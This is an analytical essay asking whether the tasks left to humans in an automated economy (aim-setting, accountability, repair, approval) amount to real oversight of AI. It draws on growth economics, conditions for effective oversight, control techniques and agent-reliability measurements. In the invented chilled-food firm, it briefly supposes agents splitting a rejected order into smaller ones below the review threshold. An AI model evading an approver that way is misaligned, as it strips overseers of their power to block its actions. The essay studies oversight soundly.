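# Would the last unautomated human tasks preserve meaningful human oversight of AI?

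## What the last human tasks are, and what oversight requires

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who usually has the authority to change what the system does. Oversight becomes a more pressing issue as firms hand work to AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input between steps. If agents and robots come to do most of the work in a firm or an economy, people may still hold some tasks, temporarily or permanently. These might include setting the machines' goals, answering for the results, repairing equipment and approving what the machines propose. Holding these tasks would give people meaningful oversight only if they understand what the systems do, can change or stop them, and have the time and the reason to do so. The alternative is nominal approval, or rubber-stamping, which almost never changes the outcome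 because the person cannot or does not check what they are approving.

Researchers disagree about the answer partly because they start from different views of where human influence comes from. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI. It expects market forces to drive most of the change, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human labour and thought, and that people lose influence as that need declines. Neither view quite matches that of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which is about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people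 can. It predicts that the human capacity to check machine work will become the scarcest resource in the economy, which seems to favour the people who do the checking, yet it calls the present arrangement, with a human in the loop, "dynamically unstable".

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

All of these arguments rest on analysing work by task rather than by occupation. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) recounts how David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane brought this approach to the study of automation in 2003. They classified tasks as routine or non-routine, and as cognitive or manual. Calculating a payroll is routine and cognitive, and fixing a leaking pump in an awkward corner is non-routine and manual. They argued that automation replaces people in routine tasks and complements them in non-routine ones. Analysing work by task also changes estimates of automation risk. *Agentic AI and Occupational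 Displacement* (2026) cites work by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn in which estimates of high automation risk fell to 9–14% across OECD countries once the analysis allowed for the variety of tasks within each occupation.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a long range of tasks, each performed by either labour or capital. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how a firm chooses how much of each to use and which tasks each performs. When AI improves or machines get cheaper, the firm moves some tasks from people to machines and reorganises around the new split. New tasks in which people have the advantage also appear, which counteracts this displacement. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call this the reinstatement effect and show that it always raises the labour share, the part of total income that goes to people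 for work. Theory alone does not settle whether displacement or reinstatement is faster. Using industry-level data, they attribute slower employment growth over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

Truck driving shows how a job can be automated one task at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy, who says that drivers also keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, secure loads, inspect the vehicle twice a day, make repairs, deal with customers and paperwork, and move the truck around a busy yard. Levy expects machines to take over some of this work, but much later than highway driving. So a trucker whose truck drives itself on the highway may still have plenty to do. The last human tasks are those that remain when this process has gone very far.

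Two things complicate any prediction of which tasks will remain. First, jobs may not be mere bundles of tasks. Narayanan suggests this in slides published by the World Bank, where he finds no identified capability at which radiologists outperform AI that would explain how the profession has fared. If he is right, nobody can predict which jobs will survive from a list of what machines do badly. Second, Catalini and colleagues think that whether work is routine no longer predicts much about whether it can be automated, and that what matters now is whether it can be measured. On their account, machines can take over any task that reduces to a metric, however prestigious or complex. That would expose much of the non-routine cognitive work that the 2003 scheme treated as fairly safe.

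### Four kinds of task that may remain

Judgment here means deciding what is wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that much of the effort in outsourced software development goes into specifying the product without ambiguity, and they expect specification to take up more of human work. Catalini and colleagues likewise foresee people as "intent directors", but they warn that agents able to plan and learn increasingly absorb the judgment that other economists' models reserve for people. People may therefore keep a narrower role than "judgment" suggests, choosing the aim while machines choose nearly everything about how to reach it.

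Accountability may require no skill at the underlying work. Someone has to answer when things go wrong, and that person provides a name, a licence or assets that claimants can recover money from. Catalini and colleagues call this function liability underwriting, meaning the ability to insure outcomes as well as generate them, and they expect income to shift towards it.

Some physical work remains because machines still lack the dexterity for it or cost too much. Narayanan and Kapoor describe present-day factory work as a mixture of monitoring machines and doing what they cannot yet do. Of the four kinds of task, this one depends most directly on how fast robotics improves.

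Another task is approval, in which a person reviews what an agent proposes before it takes effect, or what it has produced before anyone relies on it. Approval is only as good as the verification behind it, meaning the check that the work is correct and is what was wanted. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to settle into a "sandwich" in which humans set the intent, machines execute it, and humans verify and underwrite the results. They worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but prohibitively expensive to verify. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if a human must review every action, either the human becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers that halt operations at a preset threshold. They insist that a human in the loop is only one, rather extreme, model of oversight.

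The list leaves out jobs in which customers pay partly for a human presence. Catalini and colleagues expect status and human connection to sustain these jobs. Such jobs might employ many people, but musicians and companions don't supervise anything as part of their work.

### A firm with four people

An invented firm makes the roles easier to compare. It distributes chilled food to shops. AI agents forecast demand, buy stock, set prices, book lorries and write to customers, and robots move the pallets. Four people work there:

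- The aim-setter decides what the firm should pursue: which towns to serve, what margin to seek, how much waste to tolerate.
- The answerable officer is the person whom regulators and courts pursue if the food makes somebody ill.
- The technician keeps the refrigeration and the robots running.
- The approver works through a queue of actions that the agents want to take, above a certain level of cost or risk, and accepts or rejects each one.

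If the technician stayed at home for a month, the cold store would eventually warm up. If the approver did, the queue would stop moving, and if the officer did, the firm might lose its licence to trade. The aim-setter has the strongest claim to be steering the firm, but their absence would have the mildest effect. The agents would carry on buying and selling towards the old aims, perhaps quite profitably.

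Doing a necessary task, being able to stop a process and being able to direct it are different things, though arguments about human control often conflate them. A task is necessary if the process fails without it. Stopping a process means halting it, or blocking one of its steps, when one chooses. Directing it means choosing its goal and having it follow when that choice changes.

The technician does necessary work and can stop the firm by walking out, but he has no say in what it buys or whom it serves. He may also lose the power to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues count strikes among the ways people now steer the economy, and they expect unions to lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives. The approver can stop individual actions, but only those that reach her queue, and rejecting a hundred purchases does not tell the agents what to buy instead. The officer may have the legal authority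 to close the whole business but no part in its daily decisions. The aim-setter directs the firm if the agents pursue what she asked for and if she could tell when they did not.

The abilities are connected because a believable threat to stop work can win workers a say in how it is done, and they have often used it that way. Much of the dispute is about how far one ability provides another, and assuming that it fully does hides that dispute. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) avoid this assumption by distinguishing the person or institution that delegates an aim, the operator who approves, monitors or takes over, and the affected people who may do neither (the firm's shops and their customers, say). They call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

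Extensive delegation doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate extensively may still keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In principle, four people among thousands of agents could be enough to maintain control.

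### When oversight is effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer the most usable account of what the four would need to oversee the firm properly. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, and take its main purpose to be reducing risk. They identify four conditions for a person to do that reliably, each necessary and together sufficient.

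An overseer needs **causal power**, which is the ability to change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. An unattractive option still counts, such as halting a whole production line for no reason.

An overseer has **epistemic access** when she knows enough about her decision situation to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it. This requires knowing roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do.

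**Self-control** means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion or tedium can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles where so little happens that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering.

The overseer must also have **fitting intentions**, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. A racist overseer of a university admissions system who overturns high rankings of applicants of colour could fully satisfy the other three conditions.

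Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. On this account, the first three conditions also amount to moral responsibility. If the answerable officer cannot see what the agents are doing, or cannot alter it, a court may therefore hold him liable for an outcome for which he was not morally responsible in this sense. Sterz and colleagues caution against using their definition as a blueprint for law.

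The technician meets all four conditions well when the risk is a failing compressor, but poorly when it is a reckless purchasing strategy. The aim-setter has the authority to change course, but she probably learns how the firm is doing from summaries the agents write. If her bonus depends on the margin, she may not look hard at how they achieve it. The approver has causal power only if her rejections hold. If the agents split a rejected order into smaller ones below the review threshold, the purchase still goes through. Paperwork can also weaken her intention to intervene. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers may let an output stand if they must file a report after overriding the system and doubt they could justify the override.

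The approver is also short of time, much like the participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). In that study, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study consisted of design workshops with four groups of three, so it shows how the work felt but not how many errors they missed.

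Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by the reduction of risk, so someone could meet all four of their conditions, prevent every accident and still have no influence over what the firm is for. The conditions test the ability to stop or correct a process better than they test the ability to direct it. Sterz and colleagues allow that another objective, such as human autonomy, could replace risk reduction, but they do not work that version out.

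### Where the disagreement lies

Whether the four people control their firm depends on four questions, the first of which is whether being needed gives them control. Some economists expect scarce human work to become more valuable as everything around it gets cheaper (the Baumol effect). They also expect the scarcest step to limit the whole process when tasks are poor substitutes for one another (weak links). That could make the technician well paid, but it would not by itself give him a vote on the firm's aims.

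Experiments can examine whether human approvers catch the errors of an AI system that is usually right, or whether they monitor it less as their trust grows. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a statute can demand that overseers have training and authority. But Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act's text that corresponds to fitting intentions in the overseer, and a firm might respond to such a rule by giving the overseer a working role or by merely obtaining a signature.

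The last point is whether the tasks stay human at all. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power can perform all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, machines take over every bottleneck task, meaning those essential to unhindered growth. Some supplementary work, which growth does not require, may remain exclusively human, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo writes that much of today's work "may not be essential for future growth and may never ..." (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In that economy, a task could stay human because so little depends on it, which would leave the people doing it with nothing to bargain with.

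## The argument that scarce human tasks keep people in control

Suppose that, contrary to Restrepo's model, one of the tasks that growth depends on is still done by humans. As machines produce more of everything else, that task becomes the scarcest thing in the economy, and the people who do it seem to be in a strong position. Economists have worked out in some detail what happens to prices and pay in that situation, but their work gives less support than one might expect to the further claim that these people would also control anything.

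### Baumol's horn quintet

The idea goes back to *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967), a paper about why American cities kept running short of money. Baumol divides the economy into two kinds of activity. In "technologically progressive" activities, innovation and investment keep raising output per hour of labour. In the others, productivity rises only sporadically. He attributes the difference to the role labour plays. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of labour went into it, so the manufacturer can cut them. In teaching or live music, the labour more or less is the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour (five players, half an hour each), and critics and audiences would not welcome an attempt to reduce that.

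In Baumol's model, the stagnant sector produces Y₁ = aL₁ and the progressive sector produces Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt), where L₁ and L₂ are the hours worked in each sector, a and b are constants, t is time and r is the rate at which productivity grows in the progressive sector. Baumol assumes that both sectors pay the same wage, which also grows at rate r. In the progressive sector, wages and output per hour rise at the same rate, so the cost of a unit stays constant. In the stagnant sector, wages rise but output per hour doesn't, so the unit cost rises at rate r without limit, which is known as the Baumol effect. If r is 2% a year, the quintet doubles in price relative to air conditioners in about 35 years, even though the players do nothing differently.

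The outcome depends on how buyers respond as the stagnant sector's prices rise. If they insist on the same mix of concerts and air conditioners, labour has to move into the stagnant sector. If workers start out evenly split and productivity in the other sector grows 2% a year, two thirds of them are in stagnant work after 35 years and 88% after a century, while growth in total output slows towards zero. If buyers instead keep spending a fixed share of their money on each product, the stagnant sector's output shrinks relative to the rest and may eventually vanish, because the rising cost that makes human work valuable also gives customers a reason to do without it. Baumol's examples include stately houses, hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes.

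Baumol's model is also hard to apply to a world where machines do most of the work. In the model, horn players' pay rises because workers can move between sectors, so concert promoters have to keep up with what manufacturers pay. If machines do all the manufacturing, factories have no jobs to offer and that pressure disappears. Pay for the last human tasks would instead have to rise because what the machines produce is worth little without the human part.

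### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, took Baumol's insight in roughly this direction, suggesting that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The usual way to express this treats human and machine work as steps in making the same thing, rather than as separate products:

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + αₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

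Y is total output and n is the number of tasks. Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and αᵢ is a weight for how much that task matters. The important symbol is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, firms cut their relative use of it by about σ%.

When σ is below 1, tasks are weak links, and both exponents are negative. A task done in tiny amounts then has an enormous term in the sum, which reduces output to almost nothing. A task done in unlimited amounts has a term of zero, so the other tasks limit output.

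An example with two tasks shows how strong the effect is. Machines do an amount M of one task and people do an amount H of the other. Both weights are 1 and σ = 0.5, so both exponents are −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/M + 1/H). H stays at 1, since people don't get much faster, while M grows. If competition sets the pay per unit of each task equal to what an extra unit adds to output, the income divides as follows.

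| Machine output (M) | Total output (Y) | Human task's share of income | Income of the human task | Income of the machine task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 91% | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.01 |

When machine output (M) increases a hundredfold, total output (Y) less than doubles. People receive nearly all of the income, although their work has not changed, and the machines' total earnings fall by 96%. However much M grows, Y cannot exceed 1.

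These results depend on σ. If σ is 2 instead, then at M = 100 total output is 121, the human task earns 9% of income, and the economy would lose only about 17% of its output if people stopped work altogether. If σ is 1, the income shares stay constant, which corresponds to Baumol's case of buyers who keep their spending in fixed proportion. The claim that scarce human work becomes precious therefore assumes that machine output is a poor substitute for it.

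### How far weak links have held growth back

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure this for the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their March 2026 draft combines the formula above with a task model like Acemoglu and Restrepo's, in which firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

They set σ at 0.3 in their baseline. The studies they cite put the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, which in their framework is a ceiling on σ. They also point out that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. The formula predicts such a fall when an input becomes abundant but the things it works with do not.

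They then estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. (Productivity here is total factor productivity, the output growth that increases in labour and capital don't account for.) The reasoning is similar to the two-task example. Better machines on a fixed list of tasks make those tasks so cheap that improving the machines further barely raises output. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of the 42% it actually reached. Most of the actual growth came from automating more tasks, which removed one weak link after another.

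The calculation requires data on which tasks firms had automated in each decade, but no statistical agency keeps such a record, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each sector, they asked it to list a hundred or more essential tasks that people could in principle perform, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

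Jones and Tonetti call this estimate their "heroic measurement", acknowledging that much depends on a step with little evidence behind it. They have no standard errors for it yet, but plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to produce them. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the margin by which machines can be shown to have improved faster than people in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. By their formula, the growth that a freeze would certainly have prevented then falls to almost nothing, though they give no figure for it. The 87% also falls to 57% if σ is 0.1, and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, meaning that productivity would have declined. The estimate also depends on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox,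 the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines.

In the same framework, if software became infinitely productive tomorrow, GDP would rise by only 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3. Infinite productivity in cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. They simulate two scenarios:

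- If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks must always be done by people.

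The "infinite" result is a sign that the model has broken down, not a forecast. It matters for the scarcity argument because growth explodes only once automation has, in effect, removed the last weak links. Until then, people hold growth back simply because they are slow.

No one can tell from the past whether that moment will come, so Jones and Tonetti run each scenario three ways. If 3% of tasks stay human permanently, labour eventually receives almost all income, and growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. If machines reach every task, capital receives all income. In their baseline, the human share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it, and labour still receives nearly two thirds of income. In the slower scenario, growth is indistinguishable across the three versions for the next 75 years. Workers could therefore hold a strong position for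 decades while no one could tell from growth figures whether it was permanent.

The draft carries a warning that its numbers may change, and they already have. In his May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) shows growth climbing to 13% in the faster scenario. Bayesian Investor's critical blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), dates that 13% to 2040 and reports that the newer version uses a σ of 0.2.

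Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% growth by 2040, mainly on the prediction that robots will match typical human workers at general labour around the end of this decade. That prediction is bold, and the evidence for it is mostly a trend in cognitive tasks that the post extends to physical ones. But the post also objects that an economy can be full of weak links that have nothing to do with people, and this objection doesn't depend on the date. If energy limits output, the owners of power stations will gain from the scarcity, however low σ is.

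### Pay for the tasks that remain

The same logic applies inside a single job. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is useless because they are only mostly on the beat. Imas traces the underlying model, called the O-ring model, to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

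*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker with a fixed amount of time and several tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. As an invented example, suppose a job has two tasks and the quality of each equals the fraction of the day spent on it. A worker who splits the day evenly achieves 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine then does one task at a quality of 0.4, the worker can give the whole day to the other, and the result is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The value of the job's output rises by 60%, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did.

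Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise when automation is partial, because it raises the value of the remaining bottleneck tasks. They also find that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may have to automate several tasks at once even when the technology improves smoothly. They argue that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many workers will be displaced. A worker in a partly automated job could see her pay rise for years and then lose several tasks at once.

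Jones uses radiologists and Uber drivers to illustrate the difference between partial and complete automation. Radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones explains that reading scans is only part of their job, and that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its wage. Self-driving cars automate everything an Uber driver does, so the wage falls. The drivers are the clearer example, because Narayanan found no identified capability that explains why radiology has held up.

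Slow automation also doesn't guarantee good pay. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which accumulating data improves machines at their existing tasks and lets them do new ones. When that process leads towards full automation, the share of tasks done by people declines only gradually in the long run, yet growth is explosive and long-run wages stagnate. The 99% in the two-task example therefore depends on particular assumptions about who can do what, and other reasonable models don't produce it.

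### From scarcity to a veto

None of this is yet about oversight. Jones and Tonetti write about growth and incomes, and they do not discuss workers who refuse to work or who controls AI. To get from their results to human control, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Output waits on people, because only they can do some task that it depends on.
2. Those people can withhold their work.
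3. Whoever runs the process can neither replace them nor manage without them for long.
4. So they hold a veto over the process.
5. People who hold a veto can use it to decide what the AI systems do.

The models best support the claim that output depends on people, but that support is conditional. There is decent evidence that tasks substitute poorly for one another, but Jones and Tonetti assume that some tasks will stay human in one version of their simulation and drop that assumption in another. Economists have also misjudged which activities can improve. Baumol listed retailing among those whose productivity could not keep rising, yet in Jones and Tonetti's data the productivity of American retailers grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2017, the same rate as in motor vehicles. And estimates of σ come from economies in which nearly all workers were working. The formula gives zero output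 when human work stops entirely, but that case is far outside the measured range.

The models don't address withholding at all. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations the labour force grows by 1% a year and always works, and neither firms nor workers bargain over anything. The two-task example does at least show who would have to refuse. With M at 100, suppose that a hundred people share the human task equally. If one of them stays at home, output falls by about 1%. If half do, it falls by half. Only all of them together can bring it to zero, so the veto belongs to the group and is worth little to a member who can't persuade the others. (How strikes and refusals have worked in practice is a separate matter.)

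If anything, the models count against the claim that the last human workers would be irreplaceable. Scarcity gives these workers a good bargaining position, but it also gives everyone else a growing incentive to end that advantage. A firm in Jones and Tonetti's framework switches to machines as soon as they are cheaper, so if a machine can do a task at some price, workers who push their pay above that price lose the work. In the version where every task eventually goes to machines, high wages complete the automation.

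Even if all these premises hold and the workers do have a veto, others have one too. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, including the ones that earn almost nothing. In the example, output also falls to zero if the machines stop, so whoever owns the machines has a veto despite receiving only 1% of the income. So does anyone able to break something the process needs, probably including people with worse motives than the workers. In the paper that shares its title with his slides, Jones warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow the benefits, since damaging one link can do great harm. He imagines a bad actor using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

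The models don't cover the last step, from holding a veto to deciding what the systems do. The only aim in Jones and Tonetti's economy is the firm's profit, and workers have no say in that aim at any wage. Jones doesn't seem to think scarcity is enough to keep people in control either. In the slides that describe weak links as earning "high returns", he also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question about how people could retain power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, and lists it among the catastrophic risks.

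The tasks that he and Tonetti expect to stay human for decades also have little to do with supervising machines. Their examples include sitting up at night with a confused dementia patient, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. People who do such work could be indispensable without overseeing any AI, like the technician in the chilled-food firm.

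A better version of the argument might drop the veto and rely on income. If people receive most of the economy's income, they also do most of the buying, so firms have to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about declining human influence would be much weaker, at least while the income lasted. Spending gives people real but coarse influence. Customers of the chilled-food firm can stop buying from it if the food is bad or the prices are high, but they can't see how its agents choose suppliers, and they would find out about a dangerous shortcut only after it had gone wrong. Income may also be spread very unevenly among people, which the labour share doesn't measure.

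Approval looks like the exception because the scarce task is itself a form of oversight. If nothing the agents propose takes effect until the approver has passed it, she is the weak link by design. Yet H in the formula measures how much of the task gets done, so an approval she has thought about and one she has merely clicked through would both count as one unit. Output rises with H at a rate of 0.25 when M is 1 and 0.98 when M is 100, so the firm gains more from hurrying her as the agents become more productive. Gans and Goldfarb's model gives the firm more reason to let her be careful, since quality multiplies there and a careless check would spoil the whole product. Whether a firm treats her task as a quantity or a quality probably depends on how soon it suffers the consequences of its mistakes.

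Scarce human tasks are most closely tied to control when the task is choosing what to do. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A scientist who makes that choice directs the research without having to threaten to stop work. However, her control comes from the content of the task, and she would have just as much if the task were not scarce.

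## The argument that judgment and responsibility stay with people

Some writers expect much human work to become like that of a scientist choosing which hypothesis to test. They argue that as machines take over the execution, people will spend their time deciding what the machines should do, monitoring them and taking responsibility for the results. People would then not need to use the scarcity of their labor to gain control over AI, because their remaining jobs would already consist of controlling it. The argument is made both as a forecast about what businesses will find profitable and as a moral claim about which decisions people should keep, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

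### From rowing to steering

Narayanan and Kapoor make the forecast in the second part of *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but deny that it must therefore gain power, since people can limit how much they give it.

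Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI alone will do much better than people using AI. Chess is an exception, because a human paired with a chess program can hardly improve on deferring to it. They think few real tasks are like chess, because few depend so heavily on speed. Where speed does matter, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers use narrow automation for the fast parts and people control the whole system. The argument depends on their being right that few tasks are like chess, because an overseer who does best by always deferring to the AI adds nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that control will be easier if AI never becomes superhumanly persuasive, which matters a good deal to anyone whose job includes refusing an AI's requests.

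Narayanan and Kapoor expect cognitive work to change as manual work did. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs were manual labour. As machines took that labour over, people invented many ways of operating and monitoring them, and factory workers now watch assembly lines, program robots, run quality checkpoints and coordinate the response when equipment fails. This history is good evidence that jobs controlling machines can exist in large numbers, but weaker evidence that those jobs give people power, since workers who tend a production line have never had much say in what the factory makes.

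Narayanan developed the idea in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In a rowing boat, he says, the people who row also steer. Once engines moved the ship, crews didn't disappear, and large ships now have dozens of specialised roles concerned with where to go and how to get there. His main case is software engineering, which he divides into layers:

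- **Decide:** understanding what customers need, planning, and writing the specification.
- **Execute:** writing and debugging code, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with.
- **Deliver:** testing, maintenance, fitting the software into customers' systems, and understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it.

Narayanan says that AI is compressing only the execute layer and that the other two are arguably growing. That may describe 2026 well, but he also says that the deeper reorganisation of work has barely begun and will take decades, so the present split is weak evidence of the final one. Catalini and colleagues expect agents to absorb much of the planning, so they would presumably leave people a smaller "decide" layer.

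### Control without approving every step

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the forecast would fail if control meant a person approving each action. They list audits, monitoring and circuit breakers, along with other techniques from safety engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The chilled-food firm could use several of these.

| Technique | What it does | Possible use in the firm |
|---|---|---|
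| Least privilege | Gives an agent only the access its task requires | The pricing agent cannot place orders |
| Fail-safe | Puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state | Refrigeration runs at a preset temperature if its controller crashes |
| Reversible actions | Lets people undo what an agent has done | Orders remain cancellable for an hour |
| Escalation | Passes uncertain or risky decisions to a person | The buying agent asks before it uses a new supplier |
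| Formal verification | Proves mathematically that code meets its specification | The payment software provably cannot exceed the spending limit |
| Layered supervision | Has simpler, more reliable AI oversee more capable AI | A small model screens the buying agent's orders |

With these techniques in place, the approver would see fewer cases and could think about each one. Much of the human judgment would move to an earlier stage, when someone sets the spending limit and defines which decisions count as risky. Making those choices is real control, closer to directing the agents than to stopping them. It might not employ many people, because one person can set a limit that binds thousands of agents, and layered supervision gives part of the overseer's job to a machine. The better these techniques work, the less obvious it is that control will fill a growing share of human jobs.

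### Why unsupervised AI might be bad business

Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on firms' self-interest to keep judgment and responsibility with people, because errors are expensive. They acknowledge that firms will constantly be tempted to remove the people who work at the boundaries between AI systems and let the systems do larger tasks from end to end. But removing these people makes a process harder to understand and correct, and they think the resulting risk will discourage firms from going too far.

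Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes mostly from self-driving cars. Waymo, which is known for caution, leads on safety and has done well commercially. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety explains why some companies did better than others. Perhaps it does, but this is a handful of companies, and it was a regulator that took away Cruise's licence. Car crashes are also highly visible, so the pattern may not hold where mistakes are harder to see.

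Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets often fail to make firms operate safely. Meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners all competed by cutting safety, because other people suffered the harm and customers could not easily judge the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to make firms bear the cost of such harm, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. The chilled-food firm would have a business reason to oversee an agent that orders too much milk, since the loss appears within days, but much less reason to oversee one that quietly overcharges towns with only one shop.

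### The gap between capability and reliability

This reason for firms to keep people lasts only as long as the machines make expensive mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what AI systems can do and what they do reliably. Narayanan's group at Princeton has since tried to measure this gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

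An accuracy score doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. An agent that is 70% accurate might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, so a firm could give it those tasks and keep people on the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. In *New Paper* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore measured four things: whether an agent gets the same result on repeated attempts, whether it copes with reworded instructions and broken tools, whether it is less confident when it is wrong, and how much harm its failures do. They tested agents built on 14 models, released over 18 months, on a set of general assistant tasks and a simulation of customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times.

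Accuracy improved substantially over that period, but reliability improved only modestly. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that across about 24 months of models, reliability rose five or ten percentage points while accuracy "shot up". The agents were worst at detecting their own errors. On one of the two benchmarks, most models' stated confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones no better than chance. This especially undermines the escalation technique, because the approver would rely on the agent to flag the cases that need her attention.

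Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* adds newer models. The 15 agents it tracks range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, yet no more reliable on the general assistant tasks. Developers have released stronger models since.

The group's original consistency score mistakenly gave zero to any task on which the five attempts disagreed. The corrected score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five now gets 0.36. The designers also built the reliability measures so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them, and a ten-point gain in reliability doesn't mean the same as a ten-point gain in accuracy.

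The gap may also close sooner than Rabanser and colleagues expect. They admit that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if their trend continued in a straight line. They don't believe it will, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. For high-stakes unsupervised work, they want accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. At 99.9%, a firm whose agents make 10,000 purchases a month would still get ten wrong.

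In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that agents can often learn to handle unusual cases only by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which he sees as a reason to expect slow progress. Ajeya Cotra, who is debating him, asks whether skills might instead transfer from areas where training data is easy to collect. If they do, much of the business case for human supervision could disappear quickly.

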